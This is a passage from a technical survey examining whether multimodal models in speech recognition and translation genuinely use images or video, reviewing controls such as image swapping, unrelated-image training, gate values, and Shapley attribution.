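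Training a model without images can raise its score without them much further. Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On new questions from the same collection, it outperformed all the leading multimodal models and, on average, radiologists. The audio-only speech model is the same kind of baseline, because it also learned the task's patterns without images.

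A model's score without images depends on the instructions. GPT-5.1 generally scored lower when the researchers told it the image was missing and asked it to guess than when they asked the question as if the image were there. They argue that the usual practice of telling models to guess underestimates how many questions a model can answer without images.

Accuracy without the image also depends on the questions. In *HumanVQA* (2026), accuracy was 57 to 94% with the image and 49 to 60% without it, so a model could score 60% there without using the image. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), six open-weight models answered 40 to 69% of the basic questions correctly with the image but only 5 to 9% without it, so most of their accuracy on those questions must come from the image.

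Discarding every question that a model can answer without the image biases the test. Asadi and colleagues removed any question that at least one of three models had answered correctly without images, which left about a quarter of the questions on each of three benchmarks. On the remaining MicroVQA questions, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% with the images, which is below random guessing. The filter keeps the questions whose wording led all three models to a wrong answer, so the remaining questions are unusually misleading. The researchers recommend using the filtered scores only to compare the models used in the filtering. Testing a speech model only on words that the audio-only model missed would introduce a similar bias.

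Neither of the 2020 masked-speech studies that swapped images reports a test with the image blanked or removed. The best available estimate of performance without an image is the audio-only model's 36.6% at 20% masking, although that model was trained separately. The 29.3% with wrong images is not a suitable estimate because the wrong content lowered the score. Using the average image vector suggested earlier at every word of the caption would give an estimate of how well the hierarchical model itself performs without information from the image.

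### Images that differ in one object

A model that uses only the broad type of scene and a model that identifies the masked object would both do worse with an unrelated photograph. Telling them apart requires two photographs that differ only in that object.

Lan and colleagues built such pairs for POPE. They took photographs that contained the object named in the question and used an image generator to replace it with something unrelated, leaving the rest of the scene in place. This changed the correct answer from "yes" to "no". The six models they tested answered "yes" 93 to 99% of the time on the original photographs, and still did so 27 to 63% of the time on the edited ones. In one example, a model reported a baseball glove that was no longer in the picture.

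The models evidently used the object itself, since their answers often changed when it was replaced. But the rest of the scene was often enough for a "yes", though imperfect edits may explain some of these answers. Blacking out only the object's pixels had less effect than replacing the object, perhaps because the outline was still visible. "Yes" rates then were between 67 and 94%.

CoMMuTE applies the same idea to translation. According to Wang and colleagues, each ambiguous sentence comes with contrasting images and a different translation for each meaning. Each image fits only one of the translations, so a model can't do well by ignoring the images or always choosing the more common meaning.

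For the silenced "dog" in the caption about a dog jumping from a platform, the test could replace the dog in the photograph with a horse. A second edit, replacing it with a different dog, would show whether editing alone disrupts the model. The table gives the word expected from each kind of model, assuming they all write "dog" when given the original photograph.

| What the model uses | Unrelated street scene | Same scene, with a horse | Same scene, with another dog |
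|---|---|---|---|
| The object in the photograph | "man" | "horse" | "dog" |
| Only the type of scene | "man" | "dog" | "dog" |
| Only the language prior | "dog" | "dog" | "dog" |

The street scene gives the same result for the first two models, so only the horse distinguishes them. The replacement has to fit the sentence, because a model may reject an implausible word even if it identifies the object. Colors would be a good choice. For example, changing a boy's red shorts to blue leaves the scene and the grammar intact, and either color is plausible.

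The test should also record the probabilities of both words. Lan and colleagues found that edits to an image often weakened a model's preference for "yes" without changing its answer. A speech model might likewise give "horse" a much higher probability after the edit but still write "dog", and the recovery rate would not show this change.

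## Training with unrelated images or random noise

Swapping the photograph at test time shows whether a trained model depends on it, but not why that model does better than one trained without images. The improvement could instead come from regularization. An extra input, whatever it contains, may vary the decoder's input enough to make the training examples harder to memorize. Guan and colleagues suggest that regularization can also occur in language models that learn to predict all their inputs, because the extra predictions keep the model from devoting its whole capacity to fitting the transcripts.

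To test this explanation, researchers train another model of the same design on images that have nothing to do with the sentences. The gain over the audio-only model then splits into two parts:

$$R_{\text{right}} - R_{\text{audio}} = \underbrace{(R_{\text{right}} - R_{\text{unrelated}})}_{\text{needs image content}} + \underbrace{(R_{\text{unrelated}} - R_{\text{audio}})}_{\text{does not}}$$

Here $R_{\text{unrelated}}$ is the recovery rate of a model trained and tested on unrelated images. Swapping in unrelated images only at test time can't measure this rate, because they push a model trained on the correct images toward wrong predictions.

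Removing the image at test time also doesn't show whether a model needed real images to learn. In *Same Reward, Different Skills*, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters by rewarding correct answers to geometry questions with diagrams. Its accuracy rose by 23.8 percentage points. A copy trained on plain gray images gained 12.5 points when tested with the real diagrams. In a model with 7 billion parameters, training on gray images produced 78% of the gain from training on real diagrams. Almost all of these gains disappeared when the diagrams were removed at test time. The smaller model could therefore learn about half of its improvement without the diagrams, even though it needed them at test time to show that improvement.

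### Unrelated photographs in speech recognition

In *Looking Enhances Listening*, Srinivasan and colleagues applied this control to their models for silenced nouns and places. The table gives the relative improvement over the audio-only model.

| Silenced words | Photographs in training and testing | Gain in recovery rate | Cut in word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nouns | Correct | 25.5% | 9.1% |
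| Nouns | Unrelated | 2.8% | 6.2% |
| Places | Correct | 33.5% | 14.6% |
| Places | Unrelated | 3.1% | 10.9% |

(Elsewhere the paper puts the 9.1% at 4.0%, but the error rates it reports, 32.9% and 29.9%, give 9.1%.)

The recovery rate for nouns was 46.0% with audio only, about 47.3% with unrelated photographs and 57.8% with the correct photographs. So roughly nine-tenths of the gain required the correct photographs, and regularization can explain at most the remaining tenth.

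In word error rate, by contrast, models trained with unrelated photographs kept about two-thirds of the improvement for nouns and three-quarters for places. The researchers attribute this to regularization.

A rough calculation suggests that the content of the photographs did not help the model with words it could hear. Place words make up 5.4% of the corpus, so recovering 14.3 percentage points more of them should lower the error rate by about 0.8 points. With the correct photographs, the error rate fell by 3.3 points, which leaves 2.5 points of improvement on words the model could hear. With unrelated photographs, the same calculation leaves 2.4 points. For nouns, it leaves 0.9 points with the correct photographs and 1.8 with unrelated ones. The same design also cut the error rate on intact speech from 16.4% to 14.8%.

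This is the best evidence that regularization doesn't explain the recovered words, but it covers only entity masking. In the random-masking study, Srinivasan and colleagues mismatched the photographs only at test time. The encoder variant is the closest that study comes to a training control.

### Unrelated images in translation

Caglayan and colleagues call their version of the control "blinding". They trained translation systems from scratch on mismatched images, again with only the first few words of each caption visible. These are the METEOR scores:

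| Words left visible | Correct images | Unrelated images in training and testing | Text-only model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32.3 | 28.4 | 28.6 |
| 6 | 42.2 | 39.3 | 39.6 |
| 12 | 64.5 | 64.1 | 63.9 |
| 20 | 70.1 | 69.6 | 69.9 |
| All | 70.9 | 70.6 | 70.6 |

The blinded systems score within 0.3 points of the text-only model throughout, so these results show no sign of regularization. They also show how much of the drop from swapping images at test time comes from relying on the wrong images. With four words visible, a system trained on correct images and tested on wrong ones scored 25.9, compared with 28.4 for a system that had learned to ignore images.

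A control without image content can also show that a baseline is bad. In *Exploring the Necessity of Visual Modality in Multimodal Machine Translation*, Long, Tang and colleagues (2024) used BLEU to score English-to-German translations of captions. BLEU runs from 0 to 100 and is based on the share of one- to four-word sequences in a translation that also occur in a human one, with a penalty for translations that are too short. The text-only model scored 33.7. The model with images scored 38.4 when trained on images from a search engine and 37.8 when trained on blank images, so most of its 4.7-point gain did not depend on what the images showed.

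A blank image is always the same, so it can't work as noise. A more likely explanation is that the text-only model had an older and weaker design. Image content added about 0.6 points overall, but 0.1 or less on three collections with more abstract text, such as the Bible. The blank-image control therefore separates the effect of image content from the effects of all other differences between two models, including regularization.

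### Gates that close

Wu, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Good for Misconceived Reasons*, built translation systems in which the use of the image could be read off directly. A text encoder turns each source word into a vector $h_i$, and a learned linear layer turns the image features into a vector $v$ of the same length. The system then computes a gate $\lambda_i$ and adds the gated image vector to the word:

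$$\lambda_i = \sigma(W v + U h_i), \qquad h_i' = h_i + \lambda_i \odot v$$

The function $\sigma$ keeps every entry of the gate between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies the vectors entry by entry. The gate does not scale the text, which always passes through at full strength. The hierarchical attention layer in the speech model can reduce the image's weight only by increasing the audio's, whereas this gate can bring the image's weight close to 0 on its own.

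Of the two systems tested, Gated Fusion receives the photograph that belongs to the caption. The other, a retrieval model, searches a collection for the five photographs that best match the sentence and merges them into one vector by taking the largest value for each entry.

On intact English captions translated into German, the text-only model scored 41.0 BLEU, Gated Fusion 42.0 and the retrieval model 41.5. Both multimodal models ignored the image after training, even though their slightly higher scores would usually be taken as evidence that it had helped. The average gate was $4.5 \times 10^{-21}$ in Gated Fusion and $8.6 \times 10^{-13}$ in the retrieval model, and no single entry exceeded $10^{-10}$ on any test set.

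An open gate doesn't guarantee that the image matters. In an earlier system with a similar gate, Wu and colleagues found that the image vectors were about ten times smaller than the text vectors, which made the gate value meaningless. A gate of $10^{-21}$ is much easier to interpret because no image vector of plausible size could have an effect through it.

In Gated Fusion, the average gate value started above 0.5, fell to about 0.48 after one pass through the data, and then declined gradually to almost zero. The researchers suggest that the image features, which come from an already trained network, are useful while the text encoder is still untrained and become unnecessary once it has learned to represent the sentence. They suspect that the early exposure to images acted as regularization.

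### Noise and weight decay in place of images

To test this, they retrained three kinds of translation system with random numbers in place of the image features, and averaged three runs of each. Translating three test sets into German and French gave 18 comparisons. The systems with real features beat the text-only model in 14 of them, and the systems with noise beat it in 13. The systems with real features did better than those with noise in 10 comparisons and worse in 8.

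They also tried weight decay, a standard form of regularization that shrinks a network's parameters slightly at every training step. A text-only model with well-chosen weight decay did about as well as the systems with images, or better. Results were similar for translating English video descriptions into Chinese. The text-only model scored 35.8 without weight decay and 36.3 with it, while four systems with video features scored between 36.1 and 36.4. With noise instead of video, those four systems scored between 35.5 and 36.4.

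Overfitting was clearly a problem on the German captions. A text-only model with 49 million parameters scored 38.3, while one with 2.6 million scored 41.0. Choosing a smaller network raised the score more than adding images to it did, so researchers who compare their system with an oversized text-only model can easily credit the images with an unrelated gain.

### Noise when words are missing

Wu and colleagues then repeated the experiment with about 45% of the text masked. They masked every word that occurs more than 30 times in the dataset, except function words such as "the".

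| Model | BLEU | Average gate |
|---|---|---|
| Text-only | 11.39 | – |
| Text-only with weight decay | 11.66 | – |
| Gated Fusion, real images | 14.79 | 0.047 |
| Gated Fusion, noise | 11.40 | 0.032 |
| Retrieval model, real images | 16.67 | 0.011 |
| Retrieval model, noise | 12.08 | 0.010 |

When text is missing, random noise no longer helps as much as real images. Noise adds 0.01 points to the text-only score in Gated Fusion and 0.69 in the retrieval model, while real images add 3.40 and 5.28. Weight decay adds 0.27. The model designs and image features have not changed, so the missing text must have led the models to use the content of the images. This is consistent with the speech results, where unrelated photographs helped with audible words but hardly at all with silenced ones.

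Adding the images still recovered less than a fifth of the score lost to masking, since the text-only model had scored 41.0 on intact captions. Some of the hidden words don't refer to anything visible in the image. In one example, Gated Fusion correctly described little boys posing with a puppy but missed that the caption called it a family picture.

Oddly, the retrieval model gained more than the model given the correct photograph. In a separate check, its five retrieved photographs included the correct one only 39.6% of the time. The paper doesn't say whether the search used the intact sentence. If it did, the choice of photographs would have carried information about the hidden words, so the larger gain may overstate what a photograph alone can supply.

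### What the gate values measure

When text was missing, the gates opened from nearly zero to between 0.01 and 0.05, but they also opened for noise. In Gated Fusion, the average gate for noise was two-thirds of the average for real images, although the noise did not improve the score. In the retrieval model, the two averages were 0.010 and 0.011. It would be hard to tell from these gate values alone which model had received useful images.

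The gate values don't correctly rank the two systems by how much they gain from images. The retrieval model's average gate value was less than a quarter of Gated Fusion's, but its gain from images was 50% larger. As with attention weights, the effect of a gate depends on the size of the image vectors, which may differ between the two systems. The averages may also depend on how long each model trained. Gate values decline during training, and training stopped after ten passes without improvement on held-out data. With nearly half the words missing, training may have stopped before the gate values had fallen close to zero.

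*Impact of Visual Context on Noisy Multimodal NMT* tests text that was damaged without leaving placeholders. It removes vowels, articles and doubled letters from English phrases and translates them into three Indian languages. On the main test sets, the text-only model averaged 42.8 BLEU, the model trained on the correct images 43.1 and the model trained on random images 43.2. The average gate was 0.00078, or nearly closed, whether the test image was correct or random. As in the earlier results, a very small gate correctly indicated that the content of the images made no difference.

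*Robust Deep Multi-Modal Sensor Fusion using Fusion Weight Regularization and Target Learning* (2019) describes a similar problem in networks that combine several sensors. One such network learned weights that were unstable and didn't consistently reflect how important each sensor was.

One could test the speech model's attention weights in a similar way, by training the hierarchical model on unrelated photographs or noise and computing its grounding rate. If the image still received most of the weight at 90% of the recovered nouns, the published rate of 92.7% would not be evidence that the model uses photographs. The speech experiment with unrelated photographs can't be used to test this, because its model attached the image to the previous word and had no visual attention weight.

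### Training controls in larger models

*More Than Seeing* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applied the same kind of control to much larger models. It trained pairs of models from scratch at six sizes, the largest using 3 billion parameters per word. One model in each pair received images, and the other received the same text with meaningless padding of equal length in place of the images. On text that accompanies images, padding raised the model's prediction loss by 3.4% at the smallest training budget and 8.1% at the largest, so image content became more valuable with scale. On ordinary text, the difference stayed within about 0.13%. Because the padded models never received an image, the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of having learned from earlier images from the benefit of seeing the current one.

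Ye and colleagues then designed a task that a model can't solve without the image. Each picture is a plot of labeled points, and a typical question asks for the horizontal position of the lowest point. On plots with 20 points, 30 training steps with real images raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 42.5% to 74.0%. Training on gray images produced essentially no gain, whereas on the geometry questions it had produced most of the gain. Across four pairs of training runs, accuracy averaged 35 percentage points higher with real images than with gray ones.

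They also trained a version on the real images together with captions that contained the answers. It earned nearly full reward during training, but when tested with the images alone, it had gained only 12 points, compared with 32 for the version trained without captions. The model learned much less from the images when the captions gave it the answers, just as the smaller models learn less from their second input when the speech or text is intact.

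## Attribution scores that divide credit between channels

Removing one input can make a useful channel look useless. If the audio and the image each suffice alone, removing either one changes nothing. *Shapley values*, a method from the theory of cooperative games, address this by testing every combination of present and absent inputs. Let $f$ be the model's output with neither input, with audio ($A$), with the image ($V$) or with both. Each channel's credit is its average effect when added first and when added second:

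$$\phi_A = \tfrac12\big[f(A) - f(\varnothing)\big] + \tfrac12\big[f(A,V) - f(V)\big]$$

$$\phi_V = \tfrac12\big[f(V) - f(\varnothing)\big] + \tfrac12\big[f(A,V) - f(A)\big]$$

Suppose a model gives a word a probability of 10% with neither channel, 40% with audio, 20% with the image and 60% with both. Audio adds 30 points when it comes first and 40 when it comes second, so its credit is the average, 35. The image adds 10 or 20, so its credit is 15. The two credits sum to 50, the total gain from 10% to 60%.

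Neither channel gets credit for the initial 10%, which in a speech recognizer is the probability that the language prior gives the word. Audio's 70% is therefore a share of what the two inputs add to that probability, and audio could have the same share in a model that guesses most of its words from the prior.

### From two channels to many parts

In practice, researchers divide each channel into many small parts and compute a credit for each one. With $N$ parts in total, the credit of part $i$ is

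$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \not\ni i} \frac{|C|!\,(N-|C|-1)!}{N!}\,\big[f(C \cup \{i\}) - f(C)\big]$$

where $C$ runs over all sets of parts that leave out $i$. This is the average effect of adding part $i$ when the parts arrive in random order.

Parcalabescu and Frank (2022), in *MM-SHAP*, used these credits to measure how much models that take images and text rely on each. They add up the absolute values within a channel and divide by the total for both channels:

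$$\text{image share} = \frac{\sum_{i \in \text{image}} |\phi_i|}{\sum_{i \in \text{image}} |\phi_i| + \sum_{i \in \text{text}} |\phi_i|}$$

The text share is meant not to depend on whether the answer is right. If a model answers wrongly both with and without the image, its accuracy is the same, even if the image determined which wrong answer it gave. The recovery rate for masked speech has the same limitation. On a benchmark of subtly altered captions, the correlation between the text share and correctness was about 0.02 for most models and types of alteration.

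### Six recognizers that read lips

Cappellazzo, Petridis and Pantic (2026), in *Dr. SHAP-AV*, applied this measure to six speech recognizers that receive audio and a video of the speaker's lips. Three of them (Llama-AVSR, Llama-SMoP and Omni-AVSR) feed both channels into a large language model. The other three (AV-HuBERT, Auto-AVSR and Whisper-Flamingo) have a decoder that attends to the audio and video features. The recordings came from BBC programs (the LRS2 benchmark) and TED talks (the LRS3 benchmark).

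The attribution scores measure how much each slice of audio and video changed the log-probability of each word or part of a word that a model wrote, given the words already written. In the models built on a language model, a six-second recording has about 150 slices. Testing all $2^{150}$ combinations of slices is impossible, so the scores are estimates from a sample of 2,000.

They repeated this with babble, the sound of many people talking, at several volumes. At the loudest level, a signal-to-noise ratio of −10 decibels, the babble has ten times the power of the speech. The table gives the shares on LRS2 for the four models tested there.

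| Model | Audio, clean | Video, clean | Audio, −10 dB | Video, −10 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-AVSR | 65.4% | 34.6% | 46.0% | 54.0% |
| Omni-AVSR | 59.9% | 40.1% | 42.7% | 57.3% |
| Auto-AVSR | 56.5% | 43.5% | 55.3% | 44.7% |
| Whisper-Flamingo | 94.7% | 5.3% | 88.3% | 11.7% |

On LRS3, audio's share in most models fell from 63–73% on clean speech to 39–46% at −10 decibels, with video making up the rest. Auto-AVSR again barely changed, staying at about 57% audio. Cappellazzo and colleagues had expected the models to depend almost entirely on video when the noise was loudest. They suspect that the decoder keeps attending to the audio however bad it is.

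They also conclude that each model's balance is intrinsic to its design, but Whisper-Flamingo fits that conclusion poorly. At −10 decibels, its audio share was about 40% on LRS3 and 88% on LRS2. They attribute the difference to the video encoder, which had been trained on LRS3 but not LRS2, and to the smaller LRS2 training set. In *Whisper-Flamingo*, Rouditchenko, Gong and colleagues (2024) had offered a similar explanation for why video improved their model's transcripts less on LRS2. So here a low video share did go with a smaller benefit from video, and the balance depended on the training data as well as the design.

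A second analysis tracked each channel's share as the models wrote the 20 longest transcripts. On clean speech, audio's share rose from 65% to 71% in Whisper-Flamingo and from 63% to 72% in Omni-AVSR, but changed by less than 3 points in AV-HuBERT. In noise, the first two models relied least on audio around the middle of the transcript and more toward the end. Cappellazzo and colleagues suggest that the words already written help the model interpret the noisy sound. But as with attention weights, audio's share would also rise if those words only made the video less necessary.

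The third analysis compared the timing of inputs and outputs. Early slices of both audio and video contributed mostly to early words, and late slices to late words. The pattern weakened but persisted at −10 decibels. This is better evidence of useful visual input than the overall share, because it links each word to roughly the right moment in the video. However, the model might use the lips only to detect when the speaker is talking, not which sounds the speaker makes.

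### Masking in training and the shift toward video

AV-HuBERT is the clearest case of a model trained with hidden inputs. *Learning Audio-Visual Speech Representation by Masked Multimodal Cluster Prediction* (Shi, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) describes how it first learned from videos without transcripts by predicting the type of sound at masked moments. In the last round of this training, the masking rate was 80% for audio and 30% for video. The training also used *modality dropout*, which blanks a whole channel at random, so the model received both channels half the time and each channel alone a quarter of the time. In *Robust Self-Supervised Audio-Visual Speech Recognition*, Shi, Hsu and Mohamed (2022) then trained it to transcribe speech without masking or modality dropout, but with noise added to some of the recordings.

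AV-HuBERT and Whisper-Flamingo had the largest shifts, of 30 to 34 points between clean speech and −10 decibels on LRS3, but Whisper-Flamingo's published training procedure includes no modality dropout. Rouditchenko and colleagues added new layers to an already trained audio recognizer and trained them on paired audio and video, with noise, though the model's video features come from AV-HuBERT. The three models built on a language model also use AV-HuBERT's video features, yet they shifted by only 19 to 25 points. One of them, Omni-AVSR, was trained on audio alone, video alone and both, which is similar to modality dropout.

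So a larger shift is not clearly associated with modality dropout. The models also differ in design, and Cappellazzo and colleagues took the babble noise for AV-HuBERT and Whisper-Flamingo from a different collection than for the other four models. Either difference could explain the larger shifts.

In a controlled comparison, Shi, Hsu and colleagues trained AV-HuBERT with and without modality dropout, but they measured only lip-reading without sound. Modality dropout lowered the word error rate from 55.2% to 46.8% on the development recordings and from 57.0% to 55.3% on the test recordings. It therefore seems to improve what the model learns from video, though the gain on the test recordings is small.

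Which channel is missing also matters. *A Study of Dropout-Induced Modality Bias on Robustness to Missing Video Frames* (2024) finds that removing more video frames during training makes a recognizer behave more like an audio-only model. The recognizer then performs better when most of the video is missing but worse when the video is complete.

### Lip shapes and scene images

Lip video shows the speaker producing the sounds in time with the audio, so it can help with any word, including "quickly" or "the", whereas a photograph of the scene mainly helps with words for visible things. A high video share in a lip-reading model is therefore weak evidence about how a model would use a photograph.

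Some sounds also look alike on the lips, such as "f" and "v", and a group of such sounds is called a *viseme*. In *Interpreting the Role of Visemes in Audio-Visual Speech Recognition*, Papadopoulos and Harte (2025) tested whether AV-HuBERT's internal vectors contain information about visemes by training a small classifier to identify the viseme from the vectors, choosing among 13 visemes and silence. With vectors from the last layer, the classifier was right 69.5% of the time when AV-HuBERT received only video, 84.8% with video and noisy audio, and 93.3% with video and clean audio.

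Adding clean audio improved accuracy much more for some visemes than for others. Accuracy for each viseme is given as an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed and false identifications. Clean audio raised the score by only about 0.06 for "f" and "v", which are easy to see because the teeth touch the lip. It raised the score by 0.34 for a group that includes "k", "g" and "n", which speakers produce mostly inside the mouth.

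Unlike a share of credit, this result is evidence of what information the vectors contain. They distinguish lip shapes, and do so best for the sounds that are easiest to see. But the classifier only shows that the information is present, not that the decoder uses it. AV-HuBERT also combines information from neighboring moments, so some of the accuracy with video alone may come from learned patterns in which sounds tend to follow one another.

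### Zeros in place of missing inputs

Cappellazzo and colleagues replaced missing slices of audio or video with zeros when computing the credits. Like a blank image, zeros may disrupt a model that never received them in training. Suppose unfamiliar zeros in the audio channel lower the image-only result in the invented example from 20% to 10%. Audio's credit would rise from 35 to 40 and the image's would fall from 15 to 10, although the model's behavior with both inputs is unchanged.

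When Cappellazzo and colleagues removed all the audio from clean recordings, the error rates of most of the six recognizers rose by a factor of 10 to 100. The four that had trained only on audio and video together could transcribe almost nothing. AV-HuBERT and Omni-AVSR, whose training included lip-reading without sound, did better. The other four may have done worse because they are bad at lip-reading or because the missing audio disrupted them.

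Cappellazzo and colleagues argue that the trends are reliable because they masked all models the same way. This is a good argument for comparing one model at different noise levels, but a weaker one for comparing models, because AV-HuBERT learned from inputs with a whole channel set to zero. For the speech model with photographs, researchers could replace the image channel with the average image vector instead of zeros. Treating each channel as a single part would require only four runs per word, with no sampling.

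### Credit and accuracy

A channel can receive a large share of the credit without improving accuracy. Parcalabescu and Frank give an extreme example, a model that had lost the ability to judge whether a caption matches an image. It called every caption a mismatch but still had a text share of about 62%, because the inputs changed its probabilities without changing its answer. Dividing by the total also hides how large the changes were, since credits of 35 and 15 points give the same shares as credits of 0.35 and 0.15.

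Using absolute values adds to the problem, because audio that makes the model's chosen word less likely counts as much as audio that makes it more likely. If two slices of noisy audio change a word's log-probability by +2 and −2 and a video frame changes it by +1, the audio has no net effect but gets 80% of the credit. Babble may well raise the word's probability in some slices and lower it in others, so the audio share at −10 decibels could partly measure interference.

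Error rates for AV-HuBERT support this suspicion. In loud babble, Shi, Hsu and Mohamed measured a word error rate of 97.5% with audio only and 34.9% with audio and video. The version that Shi, Hsu and colleagues trained to lip-read without sound had an error rate of 28.6% on the same benchmark. The models were trained separately, but the audio seems unlikely to have contributed anywhere near 40% of the useful information.

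### Credit for joint effects

In the first invented example, audio alone adds 30 points and the image alone adds 10, but together they add 50. The extra 10 points come from the combination, and the Shapley formula gives half to each channel. An equal split is a reasonable convention, but it means that very different models can get the same credits. These figures are also invented:

| How the model uses its inputs | Neither | Audio | Image | Both | Audio's credit | Image's credit |
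|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each adds separately | 10 | 35 | 35 | 60 | 25 | 25 |
| It needs both | 10 | 10 | 10 | 60 | 25 | 25 |
| Either is enough | 10 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 25 | 25 |

The last row describes an ideal backup channel. The image gets half the credit even though removing it changes nothing while the audio is intact. Researchers need to report the four results as well as the credits to tell these cases apart.

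Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, developed a test that isolates the joint effect. They run a trained model on every pairing of the texts $t_i$ and images $v_j$ in a test set, then replace its score for each correct pair with

$$\hat f(t_i, v_i) = \frac1N\sum_j f(t_i, v_j) + \frac1N\sum_j f(t_j, v_i) - \frac1{N^2}\sum_{j,k} f(t_j, v_k)$$

The new score adds the text's average effect to the image's average effect and leaves out any effect that depends on their combination. On two sets of questions about images, designed so that neither input is enough alone, using this score lowered one model's accuracy from 70.3% to 40.5% and from 60.3% to 41.0%. On six of seven other tasks, such as judging the sentiment of posts with pictures, the best models did about as well with the new score as with the original. Some of these models had outperformed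 a simpler model that could only add the effects of the two inputs, and researchers might have taken that as evidence that the better models combined text and image.

But a model can show no change on this test and still use the image as a backup. Suppose a dog in the photograph always adds the same amount to the score for "dog". The audio outweighs that amount when the speaker's word is audible, but once the word is silenced, the same amount can be enough to make the model write "dog".

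## Tests with natural noise and failing sensors

Because every silenced word leaves the same half-second of silence, a model trained on masked speech can learn to respond to that silence by writing a plausible word and giving the photograph more weight. Real noise is less regular. A passing truck covers parts of several words, and a bad microphone blurs every word. In a footnote to the random-masking study, Srinivasan and colleagues point out that random word masking differs from the usual research on noisy speech, where steady noise runs through the whole recording.

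### White noise in place of silence

In the white-noise version of that study, Srinivasan and colleagues again compared an audio-only model with the hierarchical model. These are the recovery rates:

| Chance of masking each word | Audio-only | With image | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 33.1% | 37.4% | 4.3 |
| 40% | 26.7% | 32.1% | 5.4 |
| 60% | 21.5% | 28.1% | 6.6 |

Both models recover fewer words than with silence, but the image helps at least as much as it did with silence (4.0 to 5.6 points). The benefit therefore doesn't depend on the gap being silent.

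However, white noise is still easy to recognize as a mask. It has equal energy at all frequencies, which speech never does. It also covers a whole word and leaves most of the surrounding speech clean, and both models were trained on thousands of such bursts. A harder test would be to train a model with silences and test it with white noise. If the model then recovered almost nothing, it would have learned to respond to silence in particular, not to missing speech. The researchers had both sets of recordings but don't report this test.

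### Misspelled text

*Impact of Visual Context on Noisy Multimodal NMT* raises the same objection to placeholders in translation, which is that real text with missing information contains no mask. Deleting words instead doesn't solve the problem, because if "red" is removed from "Chinese characters on a red vehicle", the remaining phrase is correct English and a good translation should not add a color.

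The researchers used errors common on social media, such as missing vowels. They set the level of light noise by reducing it until social media users rated the results at least 4.5 out of 5 for naturalness. The text-only model averaged 49.1 BLEU on intact phrases and 45.7 with light noise.

With light noise, the best model with images beat the text-only model by 0.87 points, and the same design with random images beat it by 0.89. With heavier noise, correct and random images worked equally well, and removing the image from a trained model at test time made almost no difference. Two annotators also compared translations of 50 noisy captions, one produced with the correct image and one with a random image. In Hindi, the correct image gave the better translation 16 times and the random image 19 times. In Bengali, the counts were 12 and 13. So the images sometimes improved the scores, but none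 of these results suggest that the models used what the images showed.

One reason may be that a misspelled word is usually still recognizable. A reader can identify "metal" from "mtl", and so can a translation model trained on such errors. Images might still help with unmarked noise that makes words unrecognizable.

### Ambiguous text

Text can also lack information without containing any error. Li, Ataman and Sennrich (2021), in *Vision Matters When It Should*, used the Turkish pronoun "o", which can mean "he" or "she". They took about 90,000 English image captions, excluding those with nouns that reveal gender, such as "woman", and translated them into Turkish with Google Translate. They then trained systems to translate the captions back into English with the images. For comparison, they did the same with the standard caption dataset, which contains about 4,000 gendered pronouns, compared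 with 109,000.

One of the systems was Gated Fusion, whose gates had closed almost completely when the English captions were intact. The table gives the share of captions translated with pronouns of the correct gender, averaged over five training runs.

| Captions | Text-only | Correct images | Wrong images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected for ambiguous gender | 73.9% | 80.9% | 64.4% |
| Standard dataset | 67.0% | 72.2% | 71.7% |

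On the ambiguous captions, wrong images lowered accuracy by 16.5 points, so the system depended on the image. It learned to do so without masking. The Turkish sentences are complete, but the training data often required the image. Swapping the images doesn't show what in the image the system used. It may have used the person's appearance, or a setting in which captions more often say "he".

On the standard captions, the system with images also beat the text-only system, by 5.2 points, but it kept almost all of this advantage when given the wrong images. Without the image swap, the two gains would look similar.

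Li and colleagues also tried word dropout, which replaces random source words with a placeholder. It did not help on the ambiguous captions, where accuracy with the correct images was 79.3%. On the standard captions, 192 of Gated Fusion's translations changed when it was given the wrong images, up from 20 without word dropout. Masking had made the output more sensitive to the image but had not made the image more useful, since the BLEU scores with correct and wrong images still differed by less than 0.1 points.

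### Noisy instructional videos

Gabeur, Seo and colleagues (2022), in *AVATAR*, trained a speech recognizer with masked words but tested it on other kinds of damage. The recognizer receives the audio and two frames of the video. They trained it first on more than a million instructional videos with automatic transcripts, then on How2, a smaller collection of instructional videos with transcripts from their uploaders. During training, they masked 10% of the words, chosen either at random or from the content words (all words except very common ones such as "the").

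The How2 test recordings were damaged by dropping two random stretches of audio, each up to a tenth of the clip, by adding environmental sounds, or by doing both. Each cell below gives the word error rate of the audio-only model, then that of the model with video.

| Training | Clean | Dropped audio | Environmental noise | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How2 only, no masking | 15.7 / 15.6% | 29.6 / 28.7% | 50.8 / 47.7% | 60.5 / 57.5% |
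| Both collections, no masking | 9.8 / 9.8% | 22.0 / 21.7% | 26.0 / 25.6% | 39.1 / 39.0% |
| Both, random masking | 9.2 / 9.1% | 15.6 / 15.3% | 23.4 / 22.4% | 32.4 / 30.6% |
| Both, content-word masking | 9.6 / 9.3% | 17.3 / 16.9% | 23.8 / 22.7% | 33.8 / 32.3% |

With both kinds of damage, random masking raised the relative benefit of video from 0.42% to 5.50%. This result most favors masked training, because environmental noise doesn't resemble the masks. But masking also cut the audio-only model's error rate by 6.7 points, from 39.13% to 32.43%, and adding video to the masked model cut it by only another 1.8 points, to 30.64%. About four-fifths of the total improvement was therefore achieved without video.

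With dropped audio, the damage most like masking, even more of the improvement came from masking rather than video. Random masking lowered the audio-only error rate by 6.4 points, and adding video lowered it by only another 0.3. The model seems to have learned mainly to fill gaps from the surrounding words, as the audio-only models for spoken captions did.

The first row of the table further complicates the case for masking, because the model trained only on How2, without masking, already had a relative benefit of 5.0% from video when both kinds of damage were present. Training on the larger collection removed that benefit, and masking restored it. Gabeur and colleagues suspect that the model did not learn to use the video in the larger collection because another recognizer had produced the transcripts from the audio alone.

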